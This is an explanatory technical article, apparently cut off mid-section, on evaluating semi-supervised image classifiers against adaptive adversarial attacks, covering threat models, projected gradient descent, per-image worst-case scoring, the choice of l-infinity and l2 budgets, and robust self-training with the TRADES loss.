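# Testing semi-supervised defences against adaptive attacks at small l-infinity and l2 perturbation budgets

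## What a claim of robustness says

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. It is usually a neural network trained on pictures that people have labelled. Labelling is slow and expensive, so semi-supervised learning uses a small set of labelled images together with a larger set of unlabelled ones. In self-training, one of the oldest semi-supervised methods, an engineer trains a first model on the labelled images alone and uses it to predict labels for the unlabelled ones. The engineer then runs a second round of training that uses these predictions, called pseudo-labels, as if they were true.

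Most of the evidence on robustness in this setting comes from two datasets. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, which are colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as frog and deer. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains photographs of digits, with about 73,000 in the core training set and some 531,000 easier extras. Researchers can remove the labels from the extras to imitate an unlabelled collection.

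### Adversarial examples and threat models

A network that does very well on ordinary photographs can fail on photographs that someone has deliberately altered slightly. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adversarial example as an altered image x′ that is close to a real image x under some measure of distance and that the classifier gets wrong. The most common measures are the l-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the l2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make in the stated norm. A common budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in l-infinity. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so this attacker may change every value in the image by up to 8.

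A claim that a classifier is robust is meaningful only with a threat model, which states what the classifier is supposed to be robust against. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In the work discussed here, the goal is usually to cause any wrong answer, and the capability is to change the test image within the budget. The attacker is normally assumed to have white-box access, meaning the architecture, the trained weights and a full description of the defence. If the defence draws random numbers at test time, the attacker knows their distribution but not the draws. The white-box assumption follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that security should not depend on keeping the method secret. It is also practical, because a classifier that withstands a fully informed attacker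 also withstands a less informed one, while the reverse does not hold. Poisoning, in which an attacker plants doctored images in the unlabelled training set, is a different threat and needs different tests.

Athalye and colleagues give a model of a complete claim: 90% accuracy under l-infinity distortion of at most 0.031 (roughly 8/255), against an attacker with full white-box access. An attack refutes this claim if it pushes accuracy below 90% under those conditions. If the designers of a defence claim robustness to l2 changes of length up to 1.5, a successful attack outside that limit may be well worth publishing, but, as Carlini and colleagues point out, it does not break the defence, because the claim did not cover it. The defender also cannot rely on a limit on the attacker's computing time. Athalye and colleagues argue that a classifier is no more robust than another just because finding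 adversarial examples for it takes ten seconds instead of one. For a semi-supervised classifier, the claim should also give the number of labels and the source of the unlabelled images, since two classifiers that differ in these are hard to compare.

### Robust error, and why an attack can only bound it

The quantity at issue has an exact definition. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, write the robust error of a classifier f as

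$$\mathrm{err}^{\,p,\epsilon}_{\mathrm{robust}}(f)=\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)}\big(\exists\,x'\in B^p_\epsilon(x):\ f(x')\neq y\big),\qquad B^p_\epsilon(x)=\{x':\ \|x'-x\|_p\le\epsilon\}.$$

Here x is an image drawn at random, y is its true label, and the ball B holds every image within ε of x in the chosen norm. The robust error is the probability that the classifier gives at least one image in the ball a label other than y. Robust accuracy is one minus the robust error, and researchers estimate it as a share of test images. The ball includes x itself, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, the share of unperturbed test images that the classifier gets right.

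The words "at least one" make the claim hard to check. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values, and at a budget of 8/255 each can take up to 17 levels, so a single ball can contain up to 17 to the power 3,072 images, too many to check. Random sampling is also unlikely to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, for which a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure.

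An attack is a directed search of the ball. Call the image it returns a(x). If the classifier gets a(x) wrong, then a bad image exists and the test image x counts against the classifier for good. If the classifier gets a(x) right, very little follows: perhaps the ball contains no adversarial example, or perhaps the search missed it. Hence, for every attack a that stays within the budget,

$$\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)}\big(f(a(x))=y\big)\ \ge\ 1-\mathrm{err}^{\,p,\epsilon}_{\mathrm{robust}}(f).$$

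A model's accuracy under attack is an upper bound on its robust accuracy, and a weak attack can make the model look more robust than it is. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports a CIFAR-10 network that classifies 87.3% of clean test images correctly. At an l-infinity budget of 8/255, the same network scores 56.1% against a single-step attack, 50.0% against a seven-step attack and 45.8% against a twenty-step version of it. Even 45.8% is only an upper bound, and a guaranteed lower bound, called certified accuracy, requires a mathematical proof.

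### Projected gradient descent

Attackers guide their search with the loss L(θ, x, y), where θ stands for the network's weights, because it gives more information than whether the network's answer is right or wrong. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true label. It grows as this probability falls, so the attacker looks for the change δ, with length at most ε, that makes L(θ, x + δ, y) as large as possible.

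Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard method. It usually starts from a random point in the ball, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, takes a step of size α that raises the loss, and returns to the nearest allowed point if the step has gone outside. (The name is a historical accident: the steps climb the loss, or, what comes to the same thing, descend its negative.) With g for the gradient at the current point x + δ, the update for an l-infinity budget is

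$$\delta\ \leftarrow\ \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\epsilon]}\big(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g)\big),$$

and for an l2 budget it is

$$\delta\ \leftarrow\ \Pi_\epsilon\!\left(\delta+\alpha\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}\right),\qquad \Pi_\epsilon(v)=v\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{\epsilon}{\|v\|_2}\right).$$

The clip acts on each pixel value separately. The l2 projection Π shrinks the whole change to length ε while keeping its direction. Another clip keeps the pixel values in the valid range.

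Both steps follow one rule, set out in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019). Of all steps of length α, measured in the norm of the budget, the attack takes the one with the largest inner product with the gradient. For a two-pixel image with gradient (3, −4) and α = 0.01, the l-infinity step is (0.01, −0.01), because each pixel can move by the full amount regardless of the other. The l2 step is (0.006, −0.008), because the limit applies to both pixels' combined movement, and the pixel with the larger gradient moves further. Scaling the gradient up or down changes neither step. This helps in practice because, as Maini and colleagues note, gradients at the original images are typically too small for plain gradient steps to make much progress.

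PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst image in the ball, because the loss surface has many local peaks. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images from CIFAR-10 and the handwritten-digit set MNIST. They found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This is decent evidence that PGD comes close to the worst case on the networks they trained, although they conceded that isolated higher peaks might exist. It is much weaker evidence for a defence that causes gradient masking, in which the gradients become useless to an attack but the adversarial examples remain.

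### Training as a min-max problem

The same search serves for defence. Mądry and colleagues pose robust training as the problem

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

Adversarial training alternates between the attacker's problem, the inner maximum, and the trainer's problem, the outer minimum. For each batch of images, the training program runs PGD against the current weights, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. The justification is Danskin's theorem, by which the gradient of the inner maximum with respect to θ equals the gradient of the loss at the maximising δ, so one can solve the inner problem first and then treat its solution as ordinary training data. Strictly, the theorem does not apply, because PGD finds only an approximate maximum and common network layers are not smooth enough. Mądry and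 colleagues nonetheless saw the adversarial loss fall steadily during training. The method lowers accuracy on clean images, where their large CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training.

The inner maximum requires a label y, which an unlabelled image lacks. Robust self-training uses an ordinary classifier to give each unlabelled image a pseudo-label, then trains robustly on all the images.

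Carmon and colleagues tested whether extra images improve robustness without the compute-intensive inner search. They trained an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images (96.0% clean accuracy), used it to assign pseudo-labels to 500,000 further images from a large web collection, and trained a new network on all the images in the ordinary way. Clean accuracy rose to 96.4%, but accuracy under PGD at an l-infinity budget of 8/255 was 0%. Accuracy under an attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, but here the bound is zero, so the true figure must be zero too. Adding ten times as many images, with good pseudo-labels, therefore produced no measurable robustness at this budget. Ranking models by clean accuracy would still put this network well above the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues.

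### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Ordinary self-training isn't designed to resist attack, so plain PGD is enough to expose its weakness. Defences that are designed to resist attack are harder to judge, and it matters how the evaluator chose the attack. A fixed attack follows a procedure set without regard to the defence under test, such as PGD with its usual loss, step size and number of steps. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence has been completely specified, using knowledge of that defence and restricted only by the threat model.

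Whether an attack is adaptive or fixed depends more on when it was chosen than on its algorithm. PGD is adaptive if the evaluator first studied the defence and then chose the loss and settings to suit it. An attack adapted to an earlier defence is fixed if it is reused unchanged against a new one. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found that authors often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without asking how it should change for theirs.

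The attacker should move second in an evaluation because a real attacker faces a finished classifier with frozen weights and has time to study it. The defender cannot respond without publishing a new defence, which then has to be evaluated from the start. The defender also has the heavier burden of proof, since one successful attack is enough to refute a claim of robustness, while defending the claim requires showing that no attack succeeds. An attack's default settings are a poor substitute for an attacker who adapts to the defence because, as Carlini and colleagues observe, researchers tuned those settings against defences that already existed.

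PixelDefend, a defence from 2018, shows how large the gap can be. It uses a generative model to move each image to a nearby, more probable one before an ordinary network classifies it. Its designers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity budget of 0.031. They had dismissed an attack through the whole system because they expected the gradients to vanish and the attack to need too much computation. Athalye and colleagues replaced those gradients with an approximation and reduced accuracy to 9% at the same budget.

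Evaluation improved after this early work. Tramèr and colleagues estimated that the share of defences tested against some adaptive attack rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then took thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, almost all with adaptive tests in the original papers, and circumvented every one using techniques already in the literature. They chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't show how often defences fail in general. But it does mean that a paper's claim to have tested against an adaptive attack is weak evidence of robustness unless the paper describes the attack.

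### Scoring by the worst attack on each image

An evaluator who runs several attacks should combine their results image by image, counting an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. Suppose that a test set has 100 images and that attacks A and B each fool the classifier on 40 of them, 20 of which are the same. Each attack alone gives 60% robust accuracy, so a table with one row per attack could be misread as showing 60% overall. But both attacks succeed on 20 images, only A on another 20, and only B on another 20, so 60 images have a known adversarial example and the robust accuracy is at most 40%.

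Let c(a, x) be 1 if the classifier is right on image x under attack a, and 0 if it is wrong. With n test images, the figure to report is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\min_{a}\,c(a,x)\qquad\text{rather than}\qquad \min_{a}\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}c(a,x).$$

Athalye and colleagues recommend the left-hand formula, whose result can never be the larger of the two. The difference depends on how many of the same images both attacks fool. If A and B had fooled the same 40 images, both formulas would give 60%. If they had fooled entirely different ones, the left-hand formula would give 20%. The left-hand formula is also the one that fits the definition of robust error, which depends on whether any misclassified image exists in the ball, not on whether a particular procedure finds it.

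The rule extends to repeated runs of a single attack. Carmon and colleagues count an image as robust only if no step of any PGD restart found an error. AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks from *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), combines its attacks in the same way. A classifier with randomness at test time will eventually get almost any image wrong by chance if it is run repeatedly. In tests of two such defences, Athalye and colleagues therefore also applied a stricter criterion, under which an attack succeeded only if the classifier erred on the same image ten times out of ten. Deterministic classifiers do not need this criterion, and adding a weak attack to the set takes computing time but can never raise their score.

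## Choosing the norm and the size of the perturbation

Scoring by the worst attack on each image makes sense only if every attack searched the same ball of perturbations. The norm sets the ball's shape and the budget sets its size, and either choice can change which of two classifiers scores higher. The figures below are for a 32 by 32 colour image whose 3,072 values run from 0 to 1. A budget is ambiguous unless its scale is given, since an l2 length of 0.5 on this scale becomes 127.5 on a scale of 0 to 255.

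### What each norm permits

An l-infinity budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move all 3,072 values by about 0.031 at once, but no single value further.

An l2 budget limits the sum of the squared changes, so larger changes to some values leave less room for changes to others. With a budget of 0.5, that sum can be at most 0.25. The attacker can change one value by half its range, 25 values by 0.1 each, or every value in the image by about 0.009 (2.3/255). In general, the attacker can change k values by 0.5/√k each, so about 250 values (8% of the image) can change by 8/255.

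At these two budgets, the l-infinity attacker can change the image as a whole more than the l2 attacker can, but the l2 attacker can change a small patch far more heavily, so neither is simply stronger.

### Converting one norm into the other

Suppose that no value changes by more than e. Each squared change is then at most e², and there are 3,072 of them, so

$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2}\ \le\ \sqrt{3072\,e^2}\ \approx\ 55.4\,e.$$

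The l-infinity ball of radius e therefore lies inside the l2 ball of radius 55.4e. The two touch only at the corners of the l-infinity ball, where every value has moved by the full e.

| l-infinity budget | Radius of the l2 ball that contains it |
|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.435 |
| 0.01 | 0.55 |
| 4/255 | 0.87 |
| 8/255 | 1.74 |

A classifier that is correct everywhere in the l2 ball of radius 1.74 must also be correct everywhere in the l-infinity ball of radius 8/255. Carmon and colleagues used the same reasoning to turn a guarantee at l2 radius 0.435 into one at l-infinity radius 2/255.

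Robustness within the l-infinity ball of radius 8/255 does not imply robustness within the l2 ball of radius 1.74. The l2 ball also contains the picture in which one black pixel has turned white, since changing three colour values by 1 each gives an l2 distance of √3, or about 1.73. The l-infinity ball excludes that picture because it limits each change to 8/255. The largest l2 ball that fits inside the l-infinity ball has radius 8/255, about a sixteenth of the customary l2 budget of 0.5.

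Even in the direction that works, the rule gives only a weak guarantee. Robustness at an l2 budget of 0.5 guarantees l-infinity robustness only up to 2.3/255. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, ran AutoAttack on a CIFAR-10 network trained against l2 attacks. The network kept 70.3% accuracy at an l2 budget of 0.5 but only 29.6% at an l-infinity budget of 8/255.

When an l2 ball contains an l-infinity ball, a proof of robustness for the l2 ball also covers the l-infinity ball, and an adversarial example found in the l-infinity ball also counts against the classifier in the l2 ball. However, accuracy under l2 attacks doesn't bound l-infinity robust accuracy. For example, if l2 attacks of length 1.74 leave a classifier with 40% accuracy, its l-infinity robust accuracy at 8/255 could be higher or lower than 40%.

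### A linear classifier in both norms

How much the two norms disagree depends on the classifier, and a linear one shows the whole range. It multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight, adds up the products and chooses between two classes by the sign of the total, w·x. (Adding a constant to the total changes nothing in the argument.)

To flip the answer, the attacker has to bring the total to zero. The best moves are the two PGD steps, with w in the place of the gradient. An l-infinity step of size t changes the total by t times the sum of the absolute weights, written ‖w‖₁, and an l2 step of length t changes it by t‖w‖₂. The distances from x to the decision boundary are therefore

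$$d_2(x)=\frac{|w\cdot x|}{\|w\|_2},\qquad d_\infty(x)=\frac{|w\cdot x|}{\|w\|_1}.$$

In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) use Hölder's inequality to prove that no smaller change reaches the boundary.

Two classifiers whose weights both have l2 length 1 can differ greatly in l-infinity robustness. A dense one gives every pixel value a weight of plus or minus 0.018, so its absolute weights add up to 55.4. A sparse one gives a single value a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0, so its absolute weights add up to 1. If an image gets a total of 0.6 from both, its l2 distance to the boundary is 0.6 in both cases, and both classifiers withstand every l2 attack of length 0.5. In l-infinity, the distance is 0.6, or 153/255, for the sparse classifier and 0.011, or 2.8/255, for the dense one. An attacker with a budget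 of 8/255 can shift the dense classifier's total by 1.74, almost three times the shift needed to fool it, but that budget is far too small to fool the sparse one.

Risse and colleagues extend this from one image to a whole dataset. For a linear classifier, the share of images lost at an l-infinity budget of e equals the share lost at an l2 budget of ce, where c is ‖w‖₁ divided by ‖w‖₂. This ratio is 55.4 for the dense classifier, so the containment rule is exact there, and nobody can improve on it without knowing something about the classifier. For the sparse classifier, the ratio is 1 and the rule is too pessimistic by a factor of 55.

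To the extent that a deep network is nearly linear within a small ball around an input, the gradient at that input plays the role of the weight vector w. A network that relies on weak evidence from many pixels can therefore appear robust to l2 perturbations but fail at a small l-infinity budget.

### Customary budgets and what "small" means

On CIFAR-10 the usual budgets are 8/255 in l-infinity and 0.5 in l2. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set both for its public leaderboard of robust classifiers, and Scionis and colleagues still used them as reference points in July 2026. Experiments on SVHN tend to use smaller l-infinity budgets, such as 0.01 or the 4/255 that Carmon and colleagues chose. A budget of 0.01 is about 2.6/255, so an attacker who has to save the result as an 8-bit image can change each value by at most two levels.

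Researchers use these numbers largely out of habit. Croce and colleagues took theirs from earlier work, on the understanding that the true label should stay the same for every image in the ball. Risse and colleagues looked for reasons for the usual thresholds and reported that, to their knowledge, nobody had given any. The numbers also vary slightly. The RobustBench leaderboard marks several entries that use 0.031 (about 7.9/255) instead of 8/255.

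Some authors call a perturbation small if a person cannot see it, and others if it does not change the correct label. The definition of an adversarial example requires only that the correct label stay the same. According to Carlini and colleagues, this definition rests on the assumption that small changes in the chosen norm do not change the correct label.

Distances between images of different classes give a partial check on that assumption. If two images with different labels lie less than 2ε apart, their balls overlap and no classifier can be right throughout both. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports that the closest pair of differently labelled training images is 0.212 apart in l-infinity in CIFAR-10 and 0.094 apart in SVHN, with three bad examples out of 73,257 removed from SVHN. Half the distance is 27/255 for CIFAR-10 and 12/255 for SVHN, so at 8/255 the balls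 do not overlap in either dataset.

*Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) proves that a two-layer network built from l-infinity distances can be perfectly robust on a given dataset to perturbations of up to half the smallest distance between images of different classes. But the network in the proof in effect looks up the nearest stored image, so the proof doesn't show that it would be robust on new images.

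The distance between classes sets an upper limit on the budget, but a perturbation well below that limit may already change an image's correct label. An image can stop looking like a frog long before it matches any particular photograph of a deer. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) compared perturbed CIFAR-10 images at several l-infinity budgets in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*. They judged changes of 8/255 imperceptible. At 16/255, some images looked unchanged while others partly resembled another class. At 32/255, the changes were obvious and often altered which class a person would assign to the image.

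At an l-infinity budget of 16/255, gradient attacks on an adversarially trained network tend to add features of another class to the image, while gradient-free attacks can fool the network and leave the subject recognisable. An evaluator using this budget therefore has to separate the network's real errors from images whose correct label has changed, a problem that rarely arises at 8/255.

Addepalli and colleagues also relate an image's contrast to whether an attack within a given budget can change its label. Erasing a faint digit on a similar background takes a smaller perturbation than erasing a bold one, which is a reason to choose a smaller budget on SVHN.

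Risse and colleagues found a smallest l2 distance of 3.61 between images of different classes in a sample of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. No classifier can be both correct and robust on the two images in that closest pair at an l2 radius above half this distance, about 1.8. The customary l2 budget of 0.5 is far below this limit, but establishing robustness to an l-infinity budget of 8/255 through an l2 ball requires a radius of 1.74, which is only just below it.

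### Robust accuracy as a curve

Since no single budget has a strong claim to be the right one, an evaluator can report robust accuracy at all of them. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed treating robustness as a function of ε. Let d(x) be the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong on image x, with d(x) = 0 if it is wrong already. For n test images the curve is

$$\rho(\epsilon)=\frac1n\sum_x\mathbf 1\big[d(x)>\epsilon\big],$$

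where the bracketed term counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose that five images have distances of 0, 2/255, 5/255, 9/255 and 20/255. The curve starts at 80%, which is the clean accuracy, and falls to 60% at 4/255, 40% at 8/255 and 20% at 16/255. It can never rise, because a larger ball contains every image that the smaller one did.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes two ways to compute the curve. Some attacks search directly for the smallest successful change, so the evaluator runs them once per image and then counts the images whose smallest change exceeds each budget. For an attack that takes a fixed budget, such as PGD, the evaluator uses binary search to find the smallest budget at which it succeeds. Both methods can overestimate d(x) but not underestimate it, so the measured curve lies on or above the true one.

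The ranking of defences can change with the perturbation budget. Risse and colleagues compared small CIFAR-10 networks from four robust training methods. At an l-infinity budget of 1/255, the adversarially trained network was the best, with 62% robust accuracy. At 8/255 it was the worst, with 8%, while a network trained on a provable bound on its loss had 27%. They also proved that testing at a few extra budgets cannot rule out such a reversal in general. For any two finite, non-overlapping sets of budgets, there is a dataset and a pair of classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every budget in the first set and the other is more robust at every budget in the second.

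In practice, the ranking of defences depends more on the budget in l2 than in l-infinity. Scionis and colleagues found that 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking as the l2 budget varied. In l-infinity, they saw only one pair of curves cross beyond the customary budget, on ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs.

A curve can also show that training was tuned too closely to one budget. On two sets of greyscale images, Risse and colleagues saw the slope change at about the training budget. They read this as a possible sign that training had moved the decision boundaries just past that budget and no further. In that case, a score at the training budget would look good but would not show the drop at larger budgets. Of the 22 robustness papers they surveyed from three conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 reported a single budget and so would have missed such a drop.

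Scionis and colleagues rank classifiers by the area under the curve, relative to the area for a hypothetical classifier that is as robust on each image as the best real one. The ranking then does not depend on a choice of ε. However, large budgets also count towards the score, possibly including some at which the labels are no longer valid, so the area is a poor substitute for a claim at a stated budget.

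### The case for and against small budgets

A small budget leaves little room to dispute what counts as an error. A photograph of a frog changed by at most 8/255 per value still shows a frog, so a classifier that calls it a deer is wrong. A small budget also helps training, because at 16/255 the model is trained to assign the label "frog" to images that have begun to look like deer. Addepalli and colleagues found that raising the training budget from 8/255 to 16/255 cut the clean accuracy of PGD-based adversarial training from 81.1% to 64.9%.

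Robustness guarantees are also easier to prove for small perturbations. Carmon and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 classifiers at 8/255 but reported their l-infinity guarantee for 2/255.

Failure at a small budget is very informative. A classifier that breaks at 2/255 also breaks at every larger l-infinity budget, because the larger balls contain the same adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm-bounded attacks are a poor match for real threats, but they think a classifier that isn't robust to them will almost certainly lack more realistic kinds of robustness too. Croce and colleagues likewise call robustness to small perturbations necessary but not sufficient.

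Success at a small budget deserves much less weight. As ε approaches zero, the robust accuracy of any classifier approaches its clean accuracy, with or without a defence. In the comparison by Risse and colleagues, a network without robust training kept 40% accuracy at 1/255, 1% at 4/255 and 0% at 8/255. A new defence that scored 40% at 1/255 would therefore have done no better than that network. A faulty attack is also harder to spot at small budgets, which is one reason evaluators raise ε to check that accuracy eventually falls to zero.

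Success at one budget does not guarantee success at larger ones. Some images perturbed by 16/255 still look unchanged, which makes them legitimate attacks by any ordinary standard, but a test at 8/255 leaves them out. It also leaves out changes that a norm on pixel values measures badly. For example, shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel does not alter its subject, but it can change pixel values along sharp edges by far more than 8/255.

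Evaluators should fix the claimed budget before testing, for the label-validity reasons given above, and plot accuracy under attack against perturbation size both below and above that budget. The same plot should include an undefended network of the same architecture. If the two curves stay close together up to the claimed budget, the defence has added little robustness in that range, even if its accuracy is high.

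## Training a robust classifier with unlabelled images

The unlabelled images are used only during training. The trained classifier is usually an ordinary network with fixed weights, so standard attacks run on it unchanged. The evaluator still needs to know how the designers trained it, because the training method determines which perturbations the network was trained on, how much of a good score is due to the unlabelled images, and whether the training data could contain copies of test images.

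### The part of the risk that needs no labels

A classifier can fail on an image because it was wrong before the attacker did anything, or because its answer changes somewhere in the ball. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, turn this into a bound. If f(x′) differs from the true label y, then either f(x) already differed from y or f(x′) differs from f(x). Averaging over images gives

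$$\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{robust}}(f)\ \le\ \mathbb P_{(x,y)}\big(f(x)\neq y\big)\ +\ \mathbb P_{x}\big(\exists\,x'\in B_\epsilon(x):\ f(x')\neq f(x)\big).$$

The first term is the classification part and the second is the stability part. The stability part does not use the label y, so anyone who has the network and an image can test it by attacking the network's own prediction instead of the true label.

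Instability under attack is usually a larger problem than error on clean images. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues misclassifies 12.7% of test images before any attack, and a twenty-step attack at 8/255 makes it misclassify at least another 41.5%. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) point out in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* that the same network is almost perfectly accurate under attack on its training images. The stability it learnt on those images did not carry over to new ones. Training on more images should help, and they don't need labels for this purpose.

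Stability alone does not make a classifier useful, because a network that answers "frog" to every image is perfectly stable. Training also needs some labels, so that the network learns which answers to keep stable.

### The Gaussian model

Does robustness need more data in principle, or do current training methods just use data badly? Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, built a toy problem in which the need is real and no algorithm can avoid it. Each data point x is a list of d numbers. Its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and x equals yμ plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The learner doesn't know μ, the centre of the positive class. The natural estimate from n labelled points is

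$$\theta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i,$$

and the classifier answers with the sign of θ·x.

This is a linear classifier, so an l-infinity attacker can shift its total by ε‖θ‖₁. Carmon and colleagues write the robust error in closed form as

$$Q\!\left(\frac{\mu\cdot\theta}{\sigma\|\theta\|_2}-\frac{\epsilon\|\theta\|_1}{\sigma\|\theta\|_2}\right),$$

where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. The first fraction is the classifier's margin, and the second is the amount that the attack takes away. Setting ε to zero gives the ordinary error.

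This example uses d = 10,000, every coordinate of μ equal to 1, σ = 10 and ε = 0.3, values unrelated to pixel scales. Putting typical values of θ into the formula gives the following.

| Training data | Margin | Taken by the attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 labelled point | 1.0 | 2.4 | 84% | 8% |
| 25 labelled points | 4.5 | 2.4 | over 99.9% | 98% |
| 1 labelled and 54 unlabelled points | 4.5 | 2.4 | over 99.9% | 98% |

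With one labelled point, the estimate of each coordinate of θ is the true value of 1 plus noise ten times larger. Combining the small signals across 10,000 coordinates gives 84% clean accuracy, but the classifier still fails under attack. Averaging 25 points removes most of the noise. The attack reduces the margin by as much as before, but the margin is now large enough for the classifier to withstand it.

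The last row comes from self-training. The classifier built on one labelled point assigns pseudo-labels to the 54 unlabelled points and gets about 16% of them wrong. The learner then averages the unlabelled points as if the pseudo-labels were true. Each wrong label cancels a right one, so 84 − 16 = 68% of the signal remains, while the noise is the same as with true labels. Since the quality of the estimate depends on the square of the signal, each pseudo-labelled point counts as 0.68², or 0.46, of a labelled one, and all 54 are equivalent to 25 labelled points.

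Carmon and colleagues prove the general version. They set the noise so that n₀ labelled points bring the ordinary error down to a third or less. Bringing the robust error below 0.1% then takes either 4ε²√(d/n₀) times as many labelled points, or the original n₀ labelled points plus 288ε²√(d/n₀) times as many unlabelled points. Both results require ε²√(d/n₀) to be large enough. The constants 4 and 288 are what the proof guarantees. The number of unlabelled points needed to replace each labelled one can be much lower than these constants imply, as the factor of about two in the worked case suggests.

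The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues applies to every learning algorithm. In the notation of Carmon and colleagues, a learner with fewer than n₀ε²√(d/n₀)/(8 log d) labelled points has an expected robust error of at least ½(1 − 1/d), which is close to chance. The bound is informative only in very high dimensions. With the values in the table, the threshold is 0.12 points, so the bound does not constrain a learner with even one labelled point, and the table shows only what this learning rule needs.

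Uesato and colleagues reach the same conclusion with one labelled point and a number of unlabelled points proportional to ε²√d, if the noise is low enough. Zhai and colleagues also use one label, but they find μ by taking the direction in which the unlabelled points vary most, and use the labelled point only to decide which end is positive. Their guarantee requires a number of unlabelled points proportional to d.

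The model is limited to linear classifiers, l-infinity attacks, and unlabelled points drawn from exactly the same distribution as the labelled ones. Carmon and colleagues relaxed the last restriction by letting only a fraction α of the unlabelled points carry any signal. Self-training still works, but it needs 1/α² times as many unlabelled points in total. For example, if half the points carry no signal, the learner needs four times as many.

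A deeper limitation of the Gaussian model is that any sufficiently accurate linear classifier is automatically robust, so plain self-training produces robustness without an adversarial step. This doesn't happen on real images, as Carmon and colleagues showed with plain self-training on CIFAR-10. The Gaussian model gives a reason to expect unlabelled data to help, but it can't explain why a deep network also needs adversarial training.

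Attias, Hanneke and Mansour (2022), in *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability*, drop the assumption about the distribution and allow any class of classifiers and any set of perturbations. If some classifier in the class has zero robust error, the learner needs only as many unlabelled examples as a supervised method would need labelled ones, and the number of labels can be smaller by an arbitrarily large factor, a gap that does not occur in ordinary, non-robust learning.

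The guarantee weakens when every classifier in the class makes some robust errors. If the best classifier has robust error η, a few labels are enough to get close to 3η, but getting close to η can take as many labels as a known lower bound for supervised learning. If η is 20%, a few labels guarantee only an error of at most about 60%, which is a weak bound for CIFAR-10.

### Robust self-training with the TRADES loss

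Robust self-training carries the recipe over to deep networks. Carmon and colleagues give the network that assigns the pseudo-labels ordinary training, because its only job is to label clean images well, and adversarial training would make it worse at that. A new network then learns from all the images by minimising

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_{\mathrm{rob}}(\theta,x_i,y_i)\;+\;w\sum_{j=1}^{m}L_{\mathrm{rob}}(\theta,\tilde x_j,\tilde y_j),$$

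where the tildes mark unlabelled images and their pseudo-labels. The weight w lets the designer count the pseudo-labelled images for less, since some of their labels are wrong and some of the images may be off topic.

The robust loss comes from TRADES, a supervised training method that Hongyang Zhang and colleagues published in 2019. It has one term for each part of the risk:

$$L_{\mathrm{rob}}(\theta,x,y)=-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\;+\;\beta\max_{x'\in B_\epsilon(x)}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x')\big).$$

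Here p is the network's probability for each class. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ), measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and it is zero only when they are the same. (The TRADES paper prints the two arguments in the opposite order, but its released code uses this one.)

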